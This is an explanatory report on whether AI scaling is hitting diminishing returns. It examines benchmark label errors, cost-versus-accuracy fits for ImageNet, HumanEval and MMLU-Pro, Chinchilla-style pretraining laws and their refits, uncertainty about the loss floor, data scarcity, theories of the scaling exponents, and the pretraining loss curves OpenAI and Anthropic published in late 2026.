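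The labels are also wrong too often for a score of 95% to mean much. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 test images from 625 of the 1,000 categories. For 4.3% of the images, none of the 1,000 labels fitted. For another 9.6%, at least one label fitted, but the original did not. About 38% of the images showed objects from several categories, although ImageNet accepts only one answer for each image.

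A classifier that was always right by the new labels would therefore match the original labels on at most 86% of these images. EVA-02, a transformer and the best classifier that Kisel and colleagues tested, matched them on 90%. On nearly 6% of the images, it gave an original label that the new labels count as wrong, so it had apparently learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. A model would have to learn more of them to reach 95% on the original labels. The general model GPT-4o, which depends less on ImageNet's training labels, scored 76% on the original labels and 82% on the corrected ones.

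Estimates of the remaining true error vary. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models already exceed 95% accuracy under newer labels and scoring rules, which would meet the 5% error target. EVA-02 scored only 90% on the labels by Kisel and colleagues. It reached 96% on images whose single correct label matched the original, but these images are probably easier than average.

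### The price of a working program

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar projection for language models that write code. It uses OpenAI's measurements, published in the GPT-4 technical report, of how models of increasing size performed on 23 problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with automatic tests. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, converted compute into dollars at that rate, and converted OpenAI's logarithmic measure into the chance that a program works.

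On the resulting curve, a $10 million model succeeds 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74% and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. CSET's summary gives about 80% for a $1 billion model.

Spending 10,000 times as much as on GPT-4 cuts the failure rate from 26% to 9%, a factor of 2.9. Cost therefore grows as roughly the ninth power of one over the failure rate, close to the first ImageNet estimate. Lohn's curve is even steeper at higher success rates. He estimates that a 94.4% success rate would cost over a quadrillion dollars, whereas a constant ninth power would give less than $100 trillion. The extra steepness comes from extending the fitted formula far beyond any model that OpenAI had measured.

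Lohn chose 94.4% because it was already the record. Developers had reached it by adapting GPT-4 for programming, at a tiny fraction of a quadrillion dollars. He concluded that inventive use of existing models was bringing more progress than scaling alone.

Ordinary models have since passed that record too. CodeSOTA lists GPT-5 at 95.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 96.3% and o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, at 97.3%. Its history of the benchmark shows the best scores of 2026 at about 99%. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and Lohn's curve predicts a success rate of only about 82% for that much compute.

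These scores cover all 164 problems, while Lohn's curve covers 23. This difference probably makes the miss look smaller than it was, because GPT-4 scored 67% on the full set and 74% on the 23. Memorised answers are a more serious worry, because the problems have been public since 2021. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested on that harder coding benchmark could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Some of the rise on HumanEval may have the same cause. Still, time horizons on software tasks also rose steeply from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and memorising short exercises wouldn't produce that.

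Lohn also saw signs that diminishing returns were already discouraging developers from building larger models. Compute for the largest models had grown about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, and he found a clear slowdown after that. Growth did slow, but Epoch AI estimates that compute has still increased fivefold a year since 2020.

Lohn estimates the cost of running a model, which can't be spread over more users the way training costs can. If developers enlarge models and data together, a training budget 100 times larger produces a model with ten times as many weights, which makes each use ten times as expensive. His formula gives 24 cents per thousand tokens for a $100 million model and about $24 for a $1 trillion model. Developers have avoided most of this increase by making models smaller and storing their weights less precisely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs 5 cents per thousand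 tokens of output.

### MMLU-Pro and a curve through two models

MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, drew an S-shaped curve of MMLU-Pro accuracy against training compute. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations and levels off near 95%. Each tenfold increase in compute would then add only one or two percentage points. Shukla uses 90% on this test as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence and concludes that scale alone won't lead to it.

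The later scores look much as he predicted. In September 2026, Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 90.1%, so ten months of new models had added only 2.3 points. Vals AI has now archived the benchmark.

But the curve gives very little evidence of a wall. Shukla anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and Anthropic has not published Claude 4.1's training compute. He took the steepness from a well-known law for language-model loss, using an exponent of 0.34, but that is the law's exponent for model size. Its exponent for compute is less than half as large.

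Two data points and a borrowed slope aren't enough to locate a ceiling. Shukla reports that several other families of curves gave similar results at high compute, but the ones he names, such as the Gompertz and Richards curves, are also S-shaped and level off. His figures also imply different ceilings. He has the score rising at a rate of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ operations, with that rate shrinking by a factor of 3.6 for each further tenfold increase. If the rate keeps falling this way, the remaining gains add up to about nine points, which would take the score from 90% to 99%.

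### How a capped score imitates a hidden term

Scores on any test marked out of 100% must flatten near the top, whatever happens to the underlying ability. A hypothetical model starts by answering half the questions correctly, and its odds of a correct answer triple with every tenfold increase in compute, so its progress measured in odds never slows. The table shows its score on a test with a perfect answer key and on one where 5% of the key is wrong, so correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. If cost grows as (1/error)^k, the last column gives the apparent value of k between each row and the one above.

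| Compute | Score, perfect key | Score, 5% of key wrong | Apparent power, 5% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47.5% | |
| 10 | 75% | 71.3% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 90% | 85.5% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 91.6% | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 98.8% | 93.8% | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 99.6% | 94.6% | 17 |

With the flawed key, the last three gains are about 6, 2 and 1 points, even though the model improves at a constant rate. The score levels off just under 95%, very close to Shukla's wall.

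The effect on the apparent power is more worrying for anyone looking for a hidden high-order term. The power would settle at about 2 with a perfect answer key, but errors in the key alone make it climb from about 3 to 17, which is exactly the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Thompson and colleagues avoided the ceiling at 100% accuracy by using one divided by the error rate, since an error rate can keep halving indefinitely, but this measure doesn't correct for wrong labels.

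Wrong labels could account for a good part of the ImageNet result. Suppose five percentage points of the error come from wrong labels and the rest is fixable. When the record error fell from 11.5% to 9%, total error fell by 22%, but fixable error fell by 38%, from 6.5% to 4%. Over that range, a 12th power of one over total error corresponds to only about a sixth power of one over fixable error.

None of this proves that ability kept rising at a constant rate, since a real slowdown would flatten the scores too. A measure without a ceiling can sometimes show whether progress slowed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, HumanEval scores rose from 67% to 95%, a factor of 1.4, while the time horizon on software tasks grew about 45-fold.

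### Cost at fixed methods

The forecasts are more reliable as estimates of how much compute a given accuracy requires when methods stay the same. When the 2022 ImageNet fit includes each model's year, the power rises from about 12 to 15.5, because the year now accounts for some of the gains attributed to compute in the simpler fit. Halving the error with the methods of a single year would take about 46,000 times the compute. This figure is probably too high because of the label problem, but even a sixth power would require 64 times the compute. For code, Lohn's ninth power implies about 500 times the compute.

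Prices on MMLU-Pro support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 90.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores two points more, but Fable 5.1's output costs about 11 times as much per question at the prices and answer lengths Vals AI lists. This comparison is rough because prices include profit and the models come from different companies. Most customers also choose Fable 5.1 for harder work than MMLU-Pro. Meanwhile, the price of scoring 90% is falling. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs half as much per token as Gemini 3.7 Flash, which has almost the same score.

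How much a steep curve like this slows progress depends on how fast budgets grow and methods improve. In the dated ImageNet fit, three years of better methods are worth a tenfold increase in compute. If methods kept improving at that rate and compute grew fivefold a year, the error would fall by about 14% a year and halve in four and a half years. If methods kept improving but compute stopped growing, halving the error would take nearly 14 years.

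## Pretraining scaling laws: how steep they are and whether they bend

Pretraining loss allows cleaner experiments than benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100% and whose fitted cost curves mix results from many developers and methods. A developer can train hundreds of transformers by one method, with budgets spanning several orders of magnitude, and record how far the loss falls. Two such sets of experiments, from 2020 and 2022, produced the scaling laws that developers use to plan large training runs. Much of the argument about how steep the curves are and whether they bend concerns how to interpret these laws.

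### The first laws and an early forecast of a bend

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource limited a model, its loss fell as a power law in that resource, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute cut it by a little over 3%. The compute needed to reach a given loss grew as the 20th power of 1/loss.

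Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from these laws, but they knew the laws must eventually fail because the loss can't reach zero. They also found a contradiction in their results. Under their recipe, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about five times larger but use only about twice as much data. With data growing that slowly, the loss can fall only as roughly the 0.03 power of compute under the data law, while the compute law has it falling as the 0.05 power. At some point, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. They estimated that this happens at about 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that transformer language models would reach their best possible performance there.

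This forecast put the bend at a specific amount of compute, and it failed. GPT-4 used over 20 times that much, and models have kept improving since. The contradiction came mostly from how compute was assumed to be split between model size and data. If data grows in proportion to model size, as later experiments recommended, it grows as the square root of compute. Under Kaplan's data law, the loss can then fall as the 0.048 power of compute, so the two predictions hardly conflict.

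### The law with a floor

The later experiments came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss on text the model has not seen.
- E is the irreducible loss.
- N is the number of parameters. A/N^α is the extra loss of a model of that size, however well a developer trains it.
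- D is the number of training tokens. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the fit supplies, along with E. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

To test the law's prediction, DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less data, and it beat Gopher on most tasks.

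The cost-performance function follows from the law in four steps:

1. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND.
2. At the best split of a fixed budget, moving a little compute from data to model size, or back, gains nothing. By calculus, this happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.
3. The two extra losses therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and each is a fixed share of the reducible loss R = L − E. To lower R, the developer has to raise N as (1/R)^(1/α) and D as (1/R)^(1/β).
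4. Compute is proportional to N times D, so it grows as (1/R)^(1/α + 1/β). Equivalently, R falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With Hoffmann's exponents, αβ/(α+β) is about 0.15. Model size grows as the 2.9th power of 1/R and data as the 3.6th, so compute grows as the 6.5th. Halving the reducible loss requires a model nearly 8 times as large and about 12 times as much data, and therefore about 90 times as much compute, as given earlier.

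So pretraining's compute requirement already has a known high-order term, and it is steeper than the hidden fifth-power term in the worked example at the start. But this 6.5th power has applied since the smallest models in the fit, and there is no lower-order term for it to overtake. Pretraining has made all of its progress so far under this scaling.

It is also steeper than simple theory suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues note that mathematical results for simpler networks and training methods point to exponents of about one half for both N and D. Compute would then grow as the fourth power of 1/R, the same power Thompson and colleagues derived from their statistical argument.

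### The refit

The figure of 90 is probably too high. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same law. The new fit gave α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82. With these values, compute grows as the 5.6th power of 1/R, so halving R takes about 49 times the compute.

Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The same fault made their uncertainty ranges too narrow. Besiroglu estimated that ranges that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla.

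Other work gives similar exponents. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to Hoffmann's runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and constrained α and β to be equal. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that both exponents are one third.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Power of 1/R | Compute to halve R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
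| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 5.6 | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 5.7 | 51 times |
| Liu and Gore (theory) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6 | 64 times |

The power has stayed between about 5.6 and 6.5, a far narrower range than the fits to benchmark errors produced. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be, because three of the four rows use data at least partly from Hoffmann's experiments. However, Liu and Gore also checked their exponents against two independent families of models, Pythia and Farseer.

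### Where is the floor?

Researchers can't measure E directly, so they fit it together with the other constants, choosing the values that best match the runs. The estimate of E comes from the slight flattening of the loss among the largest models, so it depends most on the most expensive runs, which are always few.

The two fits to Hoffmann's data show how uncertain the result can be. At 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations, their predicted losses differ by about 0.01 or less, which is about as precisely as Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart. At 10²⁷ operations, the predictions differ by nearly 0.1. By Hoffmann's constants, a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly larger than GPT-4's, would reach a loss of 1.82. The refit puts the limit at that loss, so no transformer of this kind could ever reach it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term "Rashomon effect" to scaling laws.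 The statistician Leo Breiman used it for cases where quite different models describe the same data about equally well.

An error in E can create a bend out of nothing. Suppose the refit is exactly right, so that compute always grows as the 5.6th power of 1/R, but an analyst subtracts a floor that is off by 0.05. The analyst would then measure these powers:

| Compute | True power | Power measured, floor 0.05 too low | Power measured, floor 0.05 too high |
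|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 10²³ | 5.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 5.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 10²⁷ | 5.6 | 12.4 | none (loss is below the supposed floor) |

If the floor is set too low, the compute needed for progress seems to rise more steeply, just as the hypothesis predicts. If it is set too high, progress seems to need less compute, and a real steepening could go unnoticed. An error of 0.05 is plausible, since the refit puts the standard error of E at 0.03. It would also be large relative to the reducible loss, which the refit predicts to be only 0.095 at 10²⁵ operations.

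Kaplan and colleagues took the extreme case and left out the floor altogether. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tried this with six Pythia models. It changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the average squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Omitting the floor also explains most of the gap between Kaplan's 20th power and Hoffmann's 6.5th. If you plot the whole loss from the refit instead of the reducible part, compute appears to grow as the 15th power of 1/L around 10¹⁹ operations and as the 27th around 10²¹. A straight line through that region would have a slope close to Kaplan's, although the two teams trained on different text.

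A floor on loss also doesn't imply a floor on mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines the loss floor as the uncertainty about the output that remains once the model has the input. Thousands of programs may meet the same specification, so a model can't predict which one a given programmer wrote, but it can still write one that works. Some of the uncertainty comes from missing information, such as a company's existing code, and a developer can remove that part by letting the model look up the information.

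### How far the straight line reaches

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main comparison runs at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. Their advice held up when they trained Chinchilla with about 200 times the largest of those budgets. GPT-4's compute is roughly 7,000 times the top of the fitted range and Grok 4's is about 170,000 times, so the published law alone is very little evidence about models of that size. Caballero and colleagues' addition experiment showed that measurements taken before a sharp break can't reveal it.

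Hoffmann and colleagues found signs of curvature even inside the range. They fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs and got different slopes. A floor explains some of this, because it bends any plot of the total loss. But it doesn't explain their finding that the best model size grew more slowly at larger budgets, which they left to later work. This slowdown affects how a developer should divide a budget between parameters and tokens more than it affects the loss, because the loss changes little near the best split.

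Newer studies have tested the law by leaving the high-compute runs out of the fit and then predicting them. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula described Hoffmann's runs well when they fitted it to all of them. When they fitted it only to low-compute runs, its predictions were noticeably worse for runs with 50 times the compute, and they worsened further as the gap in compute grew.

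Li and Maddison attribute this to the formula ignoring batch size, which is a better explanation than a hidden term. Small batches give noisy updates, and at a fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) the noise adds loss that more steps don't remove. Their alternative formula treats training as a noisy descent on a bowl-shaped loss surface and adds up four sources of loss: the minimum that no model can get below, what a small model can't represent, what further training would remove, and the noise. Fitted to small runs, it predicted the loss of runs with up to 1,000 times the compute better than Hoffmann's formula did. No hidden term appeared over that range, though the largest run used only 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

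*Skaling* (2026) keeps exponents like Hoffmann's but, as Kaplan's formula did, lets model size and data interact instead of adding their effects. On the Farseer runs, it roughly halved the error within the fitted range and cut the error for larger models to a third. For the runs furthest from the fitted range, it was hardly better than Hoffmann's formula when both were fitted to the full set of runs, but about six times better when both were fitted to a restricted selection. Some apparent departures from the law are evidently due to faults in the formula. A missed prediction is therefore poor evidence of a real bend, though there could still be one at larger scales.

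A more sensitive test compares whole training runs. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) divided each run's reducible loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for transformers of different sizes fell on top of each other. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves matched more closely over the later part of training than repeated runs of a single model did. They proved that the curves can match like this only if the best loss at each compute budget follows a power law once the right constant is subtracted. A bend in the power law would spoil the match, and so does a badly wrong estimate of the constant.

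The test is so sensitive that poor settings can also make it fail. When Qiu and colleagues increased the data slightly too fast with model size, the final losses hardly changed but the curves no longer matched. Their transformers had only 10 million to 80 million parameters and learned to predict small images and chess moves. A leading developer could run the same comparison on its own models with little extra work, because it already records the loss throughout training.

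If the loss levels off, the cause could be a true floor, a temporary bottleneck or a skill that the model is slow to learn. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out that these can look the same over a short range and proposes ways to tell them apart. If longer training restores the old slope, the bottleneck was temporary. If a model with a different design does better on the same data, the first design caused the limit. A true floor becomes plausible only when several good designs level off at the same loss.

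### Running out of text

The law itself predicts one bend. The steady 5.6th or 6.5th power assumes that a developer can enlarge the model and the data together. By Hoffmann's estimates, a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 27 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 290 trillion. If suitable text runs out, only the model can grow, and the term B/D^β stays constant.

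With the refit's exponents, that term makes up 49% of the reducible loss at the best split, whatever the budget. A developer who has used up all the text can therefore remove at most the other 51%. The cost of getting there rises steeply:

| Cut in reducible loss | Extra compute if data can grow | Extra compute if data can't grow |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 times | 7 times |
| 40% | 18 times | 78 times |
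| 50% | 49 times | about 40,000 times |
| 60% | 170 times | no amount is enough |

This closely matches the hypothesis. Removing the first quarter of the reducible loss takes only slightly more compute than usual, so a developer might not notice the shortage, but removing the second quarter takes thousands of times more. The turn is even sharper in Majumdar's theory, where the loss depends on the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, so the scarcer resource alone determines it. If that resource is data, enlarging the model barely reduces the loss.

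But the bend comes from a shortage of text, not from the transformer, and developers can reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, though further repeats lose their value. Since the best model size grows with the data, four times the usable tokens supports about 16 times the compute. Hoffmann's team had already planned for some repetition, and their mixture went through Wikipedia 3.4 times over 1.4 trillion tokens.

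Liu and Gore argue that text may not be the limiting resource. Ordinary pretraining uses most tokens only once, so the number of tokens and the number of training steps rise together, and experiments like Hoffmann's can't show which of them lowers the loss. Liu and Gore think it is mainly the steps. If they are right, a developer with a large and varied enough collection of text could keep lowering the loss by training on it for longer. The finding about repeated text suggests that this works only for a while, at least with the methods of 2023.

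### The dispute over small exponents

Some physicists think the steepness alone is enough to reject the approach. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, started from exponents similar to Kaplan's. If loss falls as the 0.1 power of a resource, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much of that resource. In a follow-up, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) accept that this is not a wall in the strict sense, which they define as more data making the model worse. They call the situation formally free of walls but unsustainable, above all in its use of energy.

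Succi and colleagues take the slogan "there is no wall" from a review of the electricity demand of language models, but the argument they set out to answer is from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). In that paper, Liu, Liu and Gore argue that loss falls quite fast with model size, for reasons that apply to many kinds of data. Succi and colleagues present the objection as saying that Kaplan's exponents look so small only because he ignored the loss floor. Subtracting the floor raises the exponents for model size and data from under 0.1 to about a third, so halving the remaining loss takes about 8 times as much of each.

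Succi and colleagues have two replies. The first is that in numerical physics, a sound method must approach the exact answer as the computer gets larger, so an error that never vanishes is a defect and can't be used as an excuse. This seems wrong for language. A model that correctly gives each side of a fair coin a probability of one half will have a loss of 0.69 no matter how large the computer is.

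The second reply is that even if there is a floor, it makes matters worse. This reply uses a "running" exponent, the percentage by which the whole loss falls when the resource grows by 1%. As a model improves, the floor makes up a growing share of its loss, and the running exponent shrinks towards zero. If the rest of the loss falls with an exponent of one third, a floor of just 1% of the starting loss makes up most of the remaining loss once the resource has grown about a millionfold.

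The calculation is correct, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to improve a model. In a case Kaplan and colleagues had already described, someone adds random tokens to every test text. Every model's loss rises by the same amount and the running exponent falls, but no model gets worse and no improvement takes more compute than before. They concluded that the distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a large gain in quality. The figure of 1,024 is also wrong for the whole loss, because with a floor near 1.8, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 2.

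The objection still holds in part, because each halving of the reducible loss takes 49 to 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate one halving takes between two and a half and three years if methods don't improve. Energy use can't keep growing at anything like that rate for decades, so Succi and colleagues are right that scale alone can't deliver many more halvings. But we can't tell from the exponents whether people need many more.

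### Why the exponents are small

A theory of the exponents might predict whether they hold for models much larger than those tested. Several theories exist, but they attribute the exponents to different causes.

Succi and colleagues favour a geometrical account by Sharma and Kaplan. It treats a model as learning a smooth function by dividing the space of possible inputs into N small cells and fitting a simple formula in each. In d dimensions, halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many cells. With straight-line fits, the squared error falls as the fourth power of the width, so it falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent, 4/d, is below 0.1 above 40 dimensions, and Succi and colleagues put language at around 100 dimensions, which gives 0.04. They add that rough functions, like the velocities in a turbulent fluid, would have even smaller exponents.

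The error in this account goes to zero as N grows, so it corresponds to the reducible loss, whose measured exponent is about 0.34. That exponent would mean that language has only about 12 dimensions, so either the estimate of 100 dimensions is far too high or the account leaves out something important.

The more common explanation is that language itself follows power laws, with a few very frequent patterns and a great many rare ones. If a model learns the frequent patterns first, each further gain comes from rarer ones and takes more data and more parameters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this approach to derive the exponent for data. Majumdar derives both exponents from the dependencies between tokens in a text, but has to assume that these also follow a power law.

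Liu and Gore think that the exponents come from the transformer and hardly depend on the text. Their account has three parts:

- **Training time.** The model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. When one token is much likelier than the rest, softmax makes the corrections shrink as the model gets closer to the right answer, and the loss falls as the one-third power of training time.
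- **Width.** A model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. This is called superposition, and the loss it causes falls in proportion to one over the width.
- **Depth.** The layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. The loss from this source falls in proportion to one over the number of layers.

The number of parameters, N, grows as the width squared times the number of layers. If a developer increases width and layers in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, and the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3). If the loss due to data also falls with an exponent of one third, compute grows as the sixth power of 1/R. The fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models are good, although Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance for their main fits and left out runs with too little training.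 *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found similar scaling in models that write by refining a whole text at once, which is compatible with a common cause.

None of these theories predicts that compute requirements will rise more steeply while model size, data and training time all grow in step. In Liu and Gore's theory, the leading terms keep their exponents and the corrections to them shrink as models get larger. The geometrical theory gives a constant exponent for any given kind of data. The theories based on language are less reassuring, because their exponent holds only as far as the power law in the text does, and nobody has checked whether that law extends to the very rare patterns a much larger model would have to learn. If frequency falls more slowly among those patterns than among the common ones, each gain would take more compute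 than the present law implies, and if it falls faster, each gain would take less.

The two camps also disagree about what better data would change. A different mixture of text could change the exponents if they come from the text, but would change only the constants in front if Liu and Gore are right. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on other datasets, and the best model size grew as the 0.50 power of compute on web pages and the 0.53 power on computer code. This weakly supports Liu and Gore's view, because that power depends on the ratio of α to β and would stay the same if both exponents shrank in the same proportion.

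## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

The published scaling laws rest on experiments thousands of times smaller than today's largest training runs. Developers know how far the loss fell in those large runs, but until recently they kept the numbers secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Later in November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models (models after pretraining but before RL), and Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Both companies were arguing about how to pace AI development, but their curves are also the most direct public evidence on whether frontier pretraining has slowed.

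### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested each model on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively. The losses are far below the floor of about 1.8 that researchers fitted to web text, but that floor doesn't apply here because code is more predictable.

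Pachocki associates these small differences with large changes in ability. OpenAI's researchers had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when they switched to the model at 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The first line makes the early progress look steadier than it was. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is as much as the line falls in three and a half years. The loss then barely moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of 0.876, and GPT-5.5 later scored about the same.

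### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

Random noise is the least likely explanation. A small sample of code may be unusually easy or hard, but every model is tested on the same sample, so most of that effect cancels out when the models are compared. Noise could obscure a difference of 0.002 between two models, but it is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1 spread over several models.

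A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is more serious. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. A larger vocabulary splits the same code into fewer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. If GPT-4's loss is 0.910 per token and GPT-4o's is 0.904, their total losses on the file are 910 and 859. GPT-4o would then be almost 6% better at predicting the file, but its loss per token would be less than 1% lower. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some progress in the flat years. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to a smaller vocabulary.

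The test could also have become easier for newer models. Their training data may include later versions of the same files or public code that resembles OpenAI's. If OpenAI's models helped write the code in the sample, closely related models might predict it especially well. Either effect would exaggerate the recent fall in loss.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's tokenizer, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So another company's model has reproduced more than half of the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76. This is only a partial check, because MAI-2 is also recent and Microsoft has unusual access to OpenAI's material, so the result doesn't rule out that the test is easier for recent models. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte in future, which divides the total loss by the length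 of the text instead of the number of tokens.

Using release dates for the horizontal axis matters less. The steep line falls by about 0.12 over roughly nine months. If the models behind it had really been a year apart, the fall would still be over five times as fast as before. The acceleration is probably real, although the exact ratio of seven is not very reliable.

### Why the loss stood still and then fell

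GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904, about 0.904 and 0.902. Public accounts suggest that OpenAI mostly didn't train larger base models during those years, and these losses are what one would expect if it had built all three on much the same base model and improved them with RL. The flat stretch would fit a cost curve that bends if OpenAI had instead kept spending more on pretraining without lowering the loss.

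gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticizes METR's analysis for leaving out the most ordinary explanation of the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research to a model codenamed Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the turn in the curve. The next few models made use of computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for another large run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months.

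Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the research. The timing of the hardware also fits this explanation. In 2025, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that data centers of about one gigawatt, including OpenAI's site at Abilene, would be ready in 2026 and sustain the growth in training compute.

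The phrase "failed to scale up" is worrying because a developer who hit a steep hidden term would say the same thing. Better tuning would fix an ordinary fault but not remove a hidden term. The loss fell quickly once OpenAI changed its methods, so the obstacle was at least partly an ordinary fault. The new methods could also have removed a real hidden term that affected the old ones, but forecasts of progress would be much the same in either case.

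### GPT-4.5 as a test of scaling

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the main evidence for the view that pretraining had stalled. In late 2024, when the model was still called Orion, The Information reported that it improved only modestly on GPT-4, and Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* added that developers were releasing better small models but no dramatically better large ones. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws based on the size of training runs might target a method that was nearing its limits.

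The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed at the time. It reported that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as expected, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and few customers would pay for the larger model if the smaller one could learn most of its abilities. The absence of large models from the market was therefore poor evidence about how well they worked.

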